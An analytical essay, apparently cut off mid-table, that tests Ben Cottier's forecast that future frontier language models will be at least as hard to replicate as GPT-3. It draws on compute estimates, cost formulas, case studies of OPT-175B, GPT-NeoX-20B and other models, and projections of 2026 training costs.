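# Will future leading language models be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3?

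## What the claim says and what counts as replication

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. OpenAI, an American AI company, described it publicly in May 2020. OpenAI trained it on a very large body of text, a stage that researchers call pretraining because more training for particular uses can follow. It could translate, answer questions and add three-digit numbers, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for these tasks. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and sold access to it, so anyone who wanted to own, inspect and alter a model like GPT-3 had to build one.

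In 2022 Ben Cottier, then a research fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied who had managed to replicate GPT-3 and what had held the others back. Rethink Priorities published the results that December as *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts built on case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of models, code, data and ideas from one developer to another. He concluded that future state-of-the-art pretrained language models would be at least as difficult to replicate as GPT-3. State-of-the-art models, or frontier models, are the most capable in existence at a given date.

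### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They start out random, so the network's predictions are worthless at first. The developer then feeds in text as tokens, each of which is a short word or part of a longer one. The training program compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually come next and adjusts the parameters to make the predictions more accurate. GPT-3's training used 300 billion tokens.

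All this takes arithmetic. The number of operations is the training compute, which researchers count in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. A simple approximation links it to the other two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The factor of six arises because, for each parameter and token, the computer does about two operations to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For GPT-3 that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15e23 FLOP (315 followed by 21 zeros).

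The figure covers only the final training run, which produced the finished model. Developers also use compute for smaller experiments, tests and failed runs, and anyone who has never trained a large model should expect plenty of those.

### Why Cottier expected replication to stay hard

Cottier based the claim mainly on access to compute, which appeared to be the largest obstacle in his case studies for developers who wanted a model like GPT-3. Machine learning and engineering expertise came second. The Rethink Priorities summary estimates that, for an average project of this kind, total compute costs 16 times as much as labour (90% confidence interval 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as gathering the raw training text (7 to 97). The labour figure covers only salaries, not the cost of finding qualified people, so the true ratio of compute to talent costs is probably below 16.

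In *Publication decisions for large language models* (2022), Cottier expected compute to remain the largest bottleneck until the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He reasoned that more compute and data would most likely drive the improvement of pretrained models, in which case each new leader would have spent heavily and followers would need comparable resources. He thought that groups that favour openness would keep reproducing closed models and giving them away for some years. But he thought it more than 50% likely that after five years this source of diffusion would have shrunk substantially, either because the leaders had moved too far ahead for anyone to replicate their models or because the groups themselves had come to think publication too dangerous.

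The evidence for all of this is fairly thin, as Cottier readily acknowledged. He rated his predictions about future diffusion at low to medium confidence, generalised from a few cases in one area of AI, and took little account of anything published after September 2022. When asked how much his conclusions depended on using GPT-3 as the reference point, he guessed that his probabilities for the general claims would move by 20 percentage points on average if the case studies did not generalise at all.

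The claim mattered to Cottier for policy because, if the best models stay expensive to replicate, limiting access to large quantities of AI chips slows their spread. He wanted to slow it because he thought diffusion could bring transformative AI sooner and increase the number of contenders to build it. Of the three technical inputs (compute, data and algorithmic insights), he thought compute was the most worth restricting, partly because it seemed the easiest to govern. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues more modestly that governments may sometimes do well to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

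The policy also needs a second condition. According to Cottier, GPT-3 spread slowly because training such a model was very expensive and the developers who had one did not publish its weights (the trained parameters, which are all anyone needs to run a copy). If training became affordable while the weights stayed private, a developer who wanted to keep its lead would have to rely more on guarding its methods, and Cottier expected that limiting diffusion would then be harder overall.

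### Replicating a model and matching it

Cottier defines replication strictly. The new model must have the same architecture, or network design, as the original. Its developer must train it from random initialisation rather than from somebody else's weights. Its performance must be within 2% of the original's on the same benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

Cottier calls the 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary. He chose it partly because Meta had described OPT-175B, the model it built to reproduce GPT-3, as comparable to GPT-3. On the 14 benchmarks with results for both models, OPT-175B scored about 2% worse on average, so the only explicit attempt that succeeded by this definition is right at the threshold. Cottier later commented that if he were starting the project at that point, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication.

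Under a stricter test of replication, GPT-3 went longer without a replica, so it looks harder to replicate. That raises the standard later models must meet to count as "at least as difficult".

A developer matches a model by reaching its performance with any design and by any route, which is a looser standard than replication. Matching and replication can happen at very different times for the same model. Seven months after GPT-3's publication, DeepMind, a British AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3. The first replication by Cottier's definition came after 23 months.

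The routes can also differ in how much compute they need. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of training text. Cottier used them to find the model that would reach GPT-3's predicted performance with the least compute. It has about 15 billion parameters and is trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. By the approximation above, that takes 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion, or about 1.05e23 FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 needed. Such a model would match GPT-3 but not replicate it, because a network less than a tenth of the size does not have an identical architecture.

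Cottier also uses a third term, "GPT-3-like model", for any dense text-predicting model trained with at least 1e23 FLOP. (In a dense model, every parameter is used to process every token.) The term depends on architecture and training compute rather than performance, so it can include a mediocre model and exclude a very capable one that uses only part of its network for each token.

The strict definition requires a developer to copy an architecture exactly, which it can do only if it knows the architecture. The developers in all of Cottier's case studies had published theirs, but he was 70% confident that the leading developers would publish less from then on. If they stop describing their designs, strict replication will become nearly impossible to attempt, let alone confirm, and the claim will come true for a reason unrelated to the price of compute. Testing the reasoning about compute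 therefore requires looking at matching as well.

Models can also spread in ways that neither term covers. A developer can publish the weights, which lets others use the model without training one. Thieves or insiders can also take the weights, but Cottier did not consider this because it did not seem to have contributed to the spread of models up to then.

### Four measures of difficulty

The most common measure is the cost of the final training run. It is the easiest to estimate, since it depends mainly on training compute and chip prices, and it allows comparisons between models from different years. But it underestimates what a replicator pays.

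The total cost of the project adds the experiments, the failures and the staff. For compute alone, Cottier put GPT-3's final run at $12 million and the whole project at $49 million, about four times as much. The ratio between the two varies from team to team, and so does the price of the final run. Cottier described both in a small model:

total compute cost = K × (training compute × rental price per FLOP × share of that price paid) ÷ utilisation

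K is the project's total compute divided by the compute used in the final run. Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves. In 2022, renting NVIDIA's A100, then the usual chip for this work, cost about $0.0026 per 1e15 FLOP, so GPT-3's 3.14e23 FLOP would have cost about $0.8 million on chips running at their full theoretical speed.

Suppose a leading laboratory owns its chips, which Cottier treated as paying 30% of the rental price, reaches a utilisation of 0.5 and needs only twice the compute of the final run. It would pay about $1 million. A small team might rent at 63% of the full price, reach a utilisation of 0.3 and use five times the compute of the final run, because it learns as it goes. It would pay about $8.6 million for the same model. The inputs are rough, but the almost ninefold difference shows that the cost of replicating GPT-3 depends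 on who is paying.

The number of organisations able to replicate a model is a separate measure of difficulty, and it may be the most important one for someone worried about misuse or a crowded race. In Cottier's estimates, this number depends on the budget. He thought that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute, but that with about $10 million, four people could have done it if they had two years of full-time experience between them in training models of at least a billion parameters. Outsiders can observe who has built such a model, but an organisation that could build one may see no reason to. A count of replicas is therefore a lower bound on the number of organisations with the ability.

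The last measure is lag, the time between a model's appearance and that of an equal model from another developer. Lag depends on which dates are used, though it seems the most objective of the four measures because it requires only two dates. DeepMind's documentation dates Gopher to December 2020, but the paper announcing it came out in December 2021, so its lag behind GPT-3 is either seven months or 19. Lag also depends on motive, since a model can go unmatched for two years either because nobody else can afford to match it or because those who can have not yet noticed that it is worth the trouble. Cottier thought the second explanation applied to Google and DeepMind, which already had the engineers, data and computing power.

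A model can be harder to replicate than an earlier one by some of these measures and easier by others. Suppose model A's final run costs $10 million. Three companies could pay for a copy, but all three doubt that it is worth having, and the first equal model appears after 24 months. Some years later, model B's final run costs $200 million. By then investors believe in the technology, twenty companies can raise the money, several are already training something similar, and the first equal model appears after five months. B is twenty times as hard to replicate as A when measured by money, but almost five times as easy when measured by time, and many more organisations are able to do it. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether replication had become harder.

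### Which model, and on which day

Replicating a given model gets cheaper over time as chips and methods improve and free software accumulates. Meta trained OPT-175B two years after GPT-3, and Cottier estimates that its final training run cost $1.7 million, a seventh of what GPT-3's cost. A fair comparison between two models must therefore use the cost of replicating each at the same age. Suppose a future model costs $5 million to replicate two years after its release. That is less than GPT-3 cost at release, but about three times what GPT-3 cost at the same age, so by this measure the future model is harder to replicate.

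Cottier's claim compares how hard each new frontier model is to replicate in its own time with how hard GPT-3 was to replicate in its time. It does not imply that GPT-3 itself will stay hard to replicate. Cottier expected the opposite, and his *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) forecasts that models of roughly GPT-3's performance will spread faster as time goes on.

Both things can happen together. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of more efficient training. The "access effect" is that more actors can train a model to a given performance, and the "performance effect" is that every actor, including those at the front, can reach higher performance. A hobbyist who trains an equal of GPT-3 on a few modern chips illustrates the access effect, which is compatible with Cottier's claim. It would be evidence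 against the claim if a small company equalled the newest frontier model within months, for less than Meta spent on OPT-175B.

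## How GPT-3 was replicated between 2020 and 2022

Most of the evidence about how hard GPT-3 was to replicate comes from Cottier's study. Besides writing the nine case studies, he consulted about 30 experts, including people who had worked on Gopher, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. He also searched for every model published up to 1 September 2022 that might meet his definition of a GPT-3-like model, and found 13, including GPT-3. Two models in his case studies, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, used too little training compute to qualify but are useful as near misses.

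Developers seldom publish what they spent, so Cottier inferred it from the chips, the training time and the rental prices. His 90% intervals usually run from 0.5 to 2 times his central estimate for training compute, and from 0.4 to 2.7 times for its cost. He is about 80% confident when he calls a model better than, worse than or similar to GPT-3. He warns that his database is incomplete and that its sources are not necessarily the most reliable available. He also researched some models more than others, spending about two hours on GLM-130B and half an hour searching for details of Naver's HyperClova.

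The survey could count only announced models. Cottier thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had secret projects, though he knew of none. A reader of the study guessed that Anthropic, an AI company whose staff included the people who made GPT-3, had privately matched it by mid-2021. If so, the public record somewhat understates how many organisations had such a model and how quickly they got one.

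### The models that followed

The table lists the models in the order they probably finished training. It leaves out two of Cottier's 13 models, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA-PT, whose developers already appear in it.

| Model | Finished training | Developer and backers | Cottier's comparison with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | by May 2020 | OpenAI, on a Microsoft cluster | – |
| PanGu-alpha | about October 2020 | Huawei, Recurrent AI, Peking University, Peng Cheng Laboratory | worse |
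| Gopher | December 2020 | DeepMind | better |
| HyperClova | about May 2021 | Naver (South Korea) | plausibly as good, in Korean |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | about June 2021 | AI21 Labs (Israel), with venture capital | similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | about July 2021 | Microsoft and NVIDIA | better |
| Yuan 1.0 | about July 2021 | Inspur (China) | probably as good, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | about September 2021 | Baidu, with computing support from Peng Cheng Laboratory | probably as good, in Chinese |
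| PaLM | about November 2021 | Google | better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | January 2022 | EleutherAI, on chips lent by CoreWeave | worse |
| OPT-175B | January 2022 | Meta | similar (he later changed his mind) |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | BigScience, with French public money | similar (he later changed his mind) |
| GLM-130B | by August 2022 | Tsinghua University, with computing paid for by Zhipu.AI | probably better |

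*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's Gopher beat the best earlier results on 100 tasks, or 81% of those for which DeepMind had a comparison. The earlier results came from several systems, including GPT-3. Cottier found it difficult to compare Gopher directly with GPT-3 because the two developers presented their results so differently, but he was 90% confident that Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3.

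DeepMind was slower to replicate GPT-3 than the seven-month lag suggests. Geoffrey Irving, the last author on the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". So DeepMind had a head start of several months and a senior researcher from OpenAI. Cottier thought DeepMind had caught up unusually quickly for such a large leap in compute and engineering, and warned against generalising from this case.

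Google took about 18 months from GPT-3's publication to surpass it with PaLM, despite having more resources than almost anyone. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google could clearly have built an equivalent even before OpenAI did, but she was not sure it would have been a priority. Cottier concluded that Google was slow mainly because its researchers were relatively uninterested in scaling language models. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

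The other companies that trained models comparable to GPT-3 in 2021 differed greatly in wealth. Naver, the South Korean internet conglomerate, had total assets of about $13 billion, so a model costing a few million dollars was a minor investment. AI21 Labs had reportedly raised $34.5 million in total before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model. It trained the model about 12 months after GPT-3's publication and sold access to it much as OpenAI did with GPT-3. A young company could evidently afford to match GPT-3 within about a year if it was willing to risk a good part of its capital.

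Some entries in the table are less certain than others. One database lists HyperClova's training compute as 5.4e22 FLOP, which would make it too small to be GPT-3-like. But Naver mentioned 204 billion parameters and 560 billion tokens in its announcement, which by the usual approximation gives 6.9e23 FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's compute. Cottier settled on about 5e23 FLOP and was only 50% confident that HyperClova was at least as powerful as GPT-3. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. PanGu-alpha has 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 5e22 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's.

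"As good as GPT-3" is a loose claim for the Chinese and Korean models, because they work mainly in another language and developers rarely test them on the same benchmarks. Cottier inferred that Yuan 1.0 was probably about as good as GPT-3 because Inspur had used an eighth more training compute than OpenAI, but he did not assess the model's abilities directly.

Four models in the table come from 2022, and their developers all intended to share them. BLOOM's developer, BigScience, was an open collaboration of academic, industrial and independent researchers. Hugging Face, an AI company that had raised at least $40 million, started the project and did much of the engineering. French state research agencies contributed computing time worth about $3.4 million. A few dozen people worked on the model's design, but the engineering group had "probably three", according to Stas Bekman of Hugging Face,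 who seems to have been the lead contributor.

A research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing developed GLM-130B. On 26 April 2022, the startup Zhipu.AI offered to pay for the computing. The group began training on 768 A100 chips on 6 May and announced the model on 4 August. It reported that GLM-130B beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge; by four points on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word; and by nine points on a small version of BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks. Cottier suspected that the group had chosen benchmarks that favoured its model, but still thought GLM-130B was probably better than GPT-3 overall. Researchers had to apply for the weights. As of 15 November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could simply download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

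Based on this record, Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came either from a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million, or from a collaboration with such a company. Universities, state laboratories and independent groups had not built one alone. That fits his view that compute was the largest barrier. But he also guessed that thousands of companies could have paid for such a model, and he pointed out that outsiders can't see when a company decides not to.

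### The two explicit attempts

Most of these developers wanted a powerful model of their own, often in their own language, rather than a copy of GPT-3. Cottier found only two serious projects that explicitly set out to replicate it, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and Meta's OPT. He asked Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, whether he had missed any. Leahy mentioned a 13-billion-parameter model that the Russian bank Sber had built on GPT-3's architecture and a 6.8-billion-parameter Japanese model, probably the work of a single developer, but both were far too small to perform like GPT-3.

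EleutherAI is a collective of independent researchers founded to replicate GPT-3. It spent almost nothing of its own on GPT-NeoX-20B, because the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the chips. Two people did most of the work. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team could not feasibly search for the best training settings for a model with 20 billion parameters, so it chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for its models with 13 and 175 billion. The team found a mistake in its code when training was too far along to restart, though smaller experiments later suggested that the mistake did no harm. It could not afford to test GPT-3 fully for comparison.

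The final run took about two-thirds of the project's compute, which Biderman told Cottier was an exceptionally large share. The team had already trained several smaller models, the largest with six billion parameters, and had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, she thought they "probably got a bit lucky".

Cottier's figures for the model's training compute do not agree with each other. In one place he gives 9.3e22 FLOP and calls that roughly three times GPT-3's compute, when it is actually a little under a third. In another he gives 5.0e22. The paper's own numbers support the lower figure. Black and colleagues trained the model for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472.5 billion tokens in total. With 20 billion parameters, the approximation gives

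6 × 20 billion × 472.5 billion ≈ 5.7e22 FLOP

This is about 18% of GPT-3's training compute. Cottier argued that by December 2022 EleutherAI looked capable of producing an equal of GPT-3, because DeepMind's scaling laws had reduced the necessary compute to about 1.05e23 FLOP and the group had already used nearly that much. But on the recomputed figure, EleutherAI would have needed almost twice the compute it used for GPT-NeoX-20B. That is still a much smaller increase than a full copy of GPT-3 would require, which is more than five times the compute of GPT-NeoX-20B.

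GPT-NeoX-20B does not meet Cottier's definition of replication, since it is much smaller than GPT-3 and performs significantly worse. Even at GPT-3's size, it would not meet the definition, because Black and colleagues deliberately changed the architecture. For example, they represented word order differently and let every layer attend to all the preceding text, whereas GPT-3 alternates between layers that do this and layers that attend to only part of it.

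It is less clear why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters. Sid Black, the main contributor, told Cottier that compute held the team back more than talent did. Cottier was 65% confident that with enough compute the group could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022. But a member of EleutherAI later commented that the group had stopped at that size partly by choice. The two accounts are compatible, because a group that borrows its chips will consider how much compute it can borrow when it chooses its goals. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX was the only serious attempt at replication that Cottier counted as unsuccessful. If the group partly chose to stop, the case is weaker evidence that the price of compute stops groups that want to replicate a model from doing so.

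### What OPT-175B cost, and why it was cheaper

Meta had its own money and chips. Its researchers said their primary goal was to replicate GPT-3, and they planned to share the result with other researchers. Cottier's estimates for the two projects follow, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 (published May 2020) | OPT-175B (published May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
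| Compute for the whole project | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| From start of project to finished model | 92 days | 78 days |

The core team comprises the people who built the model and ran the main performance tests. The cost of the task had fallen sevenfold in two years, or eightfold if experiments are included, but the length of the project had hardly changed. The sevenfold figure is imprecise because the cost estimate for GPT-3 is so uncertain. Comparing the opposite ends of the intervals for the two cost estimates gives a fall by a factor of about two to 22.

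Cottier attributes most of the fall to better chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100, and Meta used its successor, the A100. In 2022 the two cost about the same to rent on Google Cloud, but the A100 could do up to 312 trillion operations a second, compared with the V100's 125 trillion. It also had up to 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32, so fewer chips could hold the model. Cottier multiplied the two advantages and concluded that the A100 could be up to six times as efficient.

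Meta also seems to have used its chips better. Reported utilisation was 47% of the theoretical maximum for OPT-175B and 21% for GPT-3. Speed and utilisation together account for a factor of about 5.6 (2.5 × 2.24), which is most of the fall. The extra memory probably should not count as a further factor, because it helps largely by raising utilisation. A model spread over fewer chips loses less time moving data between them. Cottier was unsure how different teams measured utilisation, so the split between better chips and better engineering is rough. Free software published by other companies helped with the engineering.

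Hardware failures nevertheless interrupted Meta's run often. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they trained the model on 992 A100s over about two months. In that time, these failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service. They estimate that it also restarted automatically more than 70 times. After each manual stop, they ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

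Training was also unstable. At several points the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, began to rise instead of falling. The team mainly responded by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. They also tried a simpler method of updating the parameters, but progress stalled and they switched back. Before the run, they had removed parts of their training text that seemed to make smaller models unstable.

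These problems delayed training considerably. At the highest speed that Zhang and colleagues report, 147 trillion operations a second per chip, 992 chips could do all of GPT-3's training computation in 25 days. The actual run took more than twice as long. An estimate of replication cost that assumes an uninterrupted run at full speed will therefore be much too low, even for a company with Meta's experience.

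Zhang and colleagues estimate that their project's carbon footprint about doubles when they include experiments, smaller comparison models and downtime. If spending rose in the same proportion, the whole project would have cost about $3.4 million, a little below the bottom of Cottier's interval. Cottier had assumed that experiments and failures add more than that. Carbon is an imperfect proxy for money, but the comparison suggests that an experienced laboratory may need less trial and error than he allowed for.

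### Whether OPT-175B was a replication

Meta trained OPT-175B from scratch, as Cottier's definition of replication requires. The definition also requires exactly the same architecture, but Zhang and colleagues say only that their models "largely follow" OpenAI's. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, and Meta put together its own collection of about 180 billion tokens from books, news, web pages and Reddit conversations. The definition doesn't cover training text, so even a replica that met all its conditions could have learned rather different things than GPT-3 did.

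The dispute is mainly about performance. Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks but left two out of the averages because they seemed to disproportionately favour either OPT-175B or GPT-3. On the other 14, the average gap between the models was about 2%, just small enough to meet Cottier's threshold.

A few results can noticeably change an average over so few tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. Results on another three were erratic for both models, probably because the test sets were so small. One has 56 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 1.8 percentage points. With one or several worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B's average was lower than GPT-3's. On one of the two excluded tasks, Meta's team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they ran GPT-3 through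 OpenAI's paid service, which suggests that the two companies had tested differently. These comparisons are not precise enough for a 2% threshold.

After Cottier published the study, several readers told him that practitioners who had used both models found OPT-175B far worse than GPT-3, and one added that some preferred even the much smaller GPT-NeoX. The benchmark scores evidently did not reflect this gap. Zhang and colleagues themselves report that OPT-175B handled direct instructions poorly and easily got stuck repeating itself.

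One reader who raised this complaint noted that OpenAI had kept improving the GPT-3 it sold, so users in late 2022 might have been comparing OPT-175B with a better model than the one from 2020. Cottier replied that this was probably not significant, because Meta had mostly used OpenAI's original published scores. That means the benchmark comparison was with the original GPT-3, but the disappointed users may have had a later version in mind. Some of the gap they noticed may well have come from OpenAI's later improvements, particularly in following instructions.

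Cottier largely accepted the criticism anyway, and it made him doubt that OPT-175B counted as a replication. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely to be significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. He left the rest of the study unchanged for lack of time.

His change of mind undermines two of his headline numbers. The figure of 23 months to the first successful replication no longer holds, because nobody was known to have replicated GPT-3 by the end of the study. The $1.7 million paid for a model that was worse than GPT-3, so the sevenfold fall in cost partly reflects lower quality. The evidence that other companies matched GPT-3 is much less affected. Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM all appear to have outperformed it, and that judgement doesn't depend on OPT-175B. GPT-3 was therefore extremely hard to replicate by the strict definition, even though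 several large companies matched or passed it within 18 months.

### Whether GPT-3 was a typical case

In 2019, developers copied GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, faster than they later copied GPT-3. Cottier says this is because GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much compute to train and because OpenAI offered it only as a paid service, whereas it had published the weights of smaller versions of GPT-2. Copying GPT-2 therefore cost far less, and developers had working examples to study.

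Image generators also spread more quickly. In 2022, developers with much smaller resources than OpenAI matched much of what its DALL-E 2 could do. The most visible example was Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from text. It took about 5e22 FLOP to train, a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, and its developers could use A100s. Cottier multiplied these two advantages and estimated that Stable Diffusion was about 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3. That would put the final training run at roughly $330,000, close to the $300,000 another reader had seen quoted.

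The same reader pointed out that GPT-3 was in one respect the easier model to copy, because its design is simpler and has fewer settings to get right. The hard part was the engineering, since a developer has to split such a large model across many chips and keep them working together. That fits Meta's experience, in which failing machines and unstable training caused most of the recorded problems.

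Both comparisons support Cottier's explanation, because the models that needed less compute spread sooner. But these are only two cases, and compute was not the only difference, since OpenAI had also released more of GPT-2 than of GPT-3. The comparisons also suggest that GPT-3 was unusually hard to replicate for its time. OpenAI had increased its training compute a hundredfold in a single step, when even Google had not yet decided that such models were worth building.

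Cottier guessed that his probabilities might shift by 20 percentage points if GPT-3 was unusual, so a forecast he held at 70% might drop to 50%. He called the guess an off-the-cuff intuition, and the adjustment seems rather small for a study that measures difficulty against a single model.

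## The case that each generation costs more to replicate

Cottier's case studies suggested that most developers who wanted a model like GPT-3 lacked the compute for it. His forecast extends this to later models, and it depends on four premises:

1. Better models need more training compute.
2. The leading developers keep buying more of it.
3. The compute they use grows faster than its price falls.
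4. They keep the trained weights to themselves.

If all four are true, anyone who wants a model equal to the newest one has to train it, and each generation costs more to train than the last. This argument is about money, not how long a rival would take. To conclude that fewer organisations can keep up, we would also need to show that their budgets grow more slowly than the cost of training.

### Whether better models need more compute

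DeepMind's 2022 scaling law makes the link between compute and performance precise. It predicts a model's loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is error that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The formula gives about 2.00 for GPT-3, so further training could remove about 0.31. If a developer splits its compute between parameters and tokens in the best proportion, ten times the compute removes about 30% of that removable error, and halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. A developer with no better method therefore has to multiply its compute to get a clearly better model.

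Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though, and methods do improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that Cottier later joined, collects data on both. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, attributes most progress to scale. However, the best score on Epoch's index of many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in text before they answer, and models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch gives a single growth rate for training compute over the whole period since 2020, so a new method probably accounts for much of the faster progress.

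A weaker form of the premise still holds. More compute gives a better model whatever the method, so a developer that has found a good method still gains by spending more on compute.

### How much compute the leaders have bought

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is usually estimated to have taken about 2e25 FLOP to train, some 60 times as much as GPT-3. Elon Musk's company xAI used about 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3 in February 2025 and about 5e26 for Grok 4 that July, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four to six). From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,600-fold in a little over five years, or 4.2-fold a year, near the bottom of that interval.

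Estimates like these generally cover all of a model's training, including any done after pretraining, but Cottier's claim is about pretrained models. The estimates therefore somewhat overstate what someone would need to replicate only the pretrained model.

There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026. If the growth trend has continued since July 2025, a model released in November 2026 would have taken about 4e27 FLOP to train. This is only an extrapolation, and Grok 4 used just 9% more compute than Grok 3.

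The companies' spending on compute is easier to follow. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

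Anthropic has also made spending commitments far ahead. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts them at $895.4 billion, based on the company's amended filing for a stock-market listing. Anthropic may be able to avoid some of this spending. Reuters had earlier reported expected spending of at least $518 billion over a decade, of which Anthropic would owe about 80% whether or not it used the computers (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). All these sums include computers that serve paying customers, so they don't show how much goes into training, but they do show that the leading developers expect to keep buying computing power.

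### Cottier's cost formula

Cottier's formula for a project's compute budget, in symbols, is:

B = K × S × P × Q ÷ U

B is the budget, Q is the compute used in the final run, and P is the rental price per operation if the chip ran at its full theoretical speed. S is the share of that price the developer pays, K is the multiplier for experiments and failed runs, and U is the utilisation.

Cottier derived his A100 price of $0.0026 per petaFLOP (1e15 operations) from Google Cloud's rate of $2.934 an hour. For GPT-3's 3.14e8 petaFLOP,

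P × Q = $0.0026 × 3.14e8 ≈ $816,000

The other three quantities depend on the team. Rearranging the formula gives what a team with budget B has to achieve:

U ÷ (K × S) ≥ P × Q ÷ B

Cottier calls the left side the "talent factor", since experienced teams tend to waste less and get cheaper chips. The table gives the minimum for three budgets, with a combination he thought would be enough for each.

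| Budget | Minimum talent factor | Utilisation (U) | Multiplier (K) | Share of price paid (S) | Talent factor achieved | Who could manage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.83 | a leading laboratory with its own chips |
| $3 million | 0.27 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.29 | a startup with at least $10 million and four engineers experienced with large models |
| $10 million | 0.082 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.095 | four people with two years of such experience between them |

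The 0.63 figure is Google Cloud's price for customers who committed to a year. Cottier thought a team could reach 0.35 only by owning chips or reserving them for three years.

He was 70% confident that the model was broadly right, give or take a factor of two in the budgets. Its weakest part is probably the link between experience and utilisation. The two people who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B achieved a utilisation of 0.38, almost as high as the table's assumed value for the startup. Experience seems to matter more for K, because experienced teams need fewer trial runs.

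### The same calculation for a model of 5e26 FLOP

The price of compute in late 2026 is less certain, but two rough estimates probably bracket it. For the higher one, Clawdbytes (2026), a site that summarises writing on AI, reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that succeeded the A100. If the full $15 billion paid for Colossus 1 alone, the computing power of one H100 would cost $5.71 an hour. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, which makes the price $0.0016 per petaFLOP. The true price must be lower, since the rent also covers part of the second data centre.

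The lower estimate starts from the 2022 price of $0.0026. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices fell correspondingly, three years of such gains would have reduced the price to about $0.0008.

A run of 5e26 FLOP is 5e11 petaFLOP. At full theoretical speed and with no discount, it would cost $400 million at the lower price and $800 million at the higher one, roughly 500 to 1,000 times the figure for GPT-3. The next table applies this calculation to the same three teams. The lower estimates keep the discounts from 2022, and the higher ones omit them because a lease of that size presumably already includes a discount.

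| Team | GPT-3 at 2022 prices | 5e26 FLOP, lower estimate | 5e26 FLOP, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $1 million | $0.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
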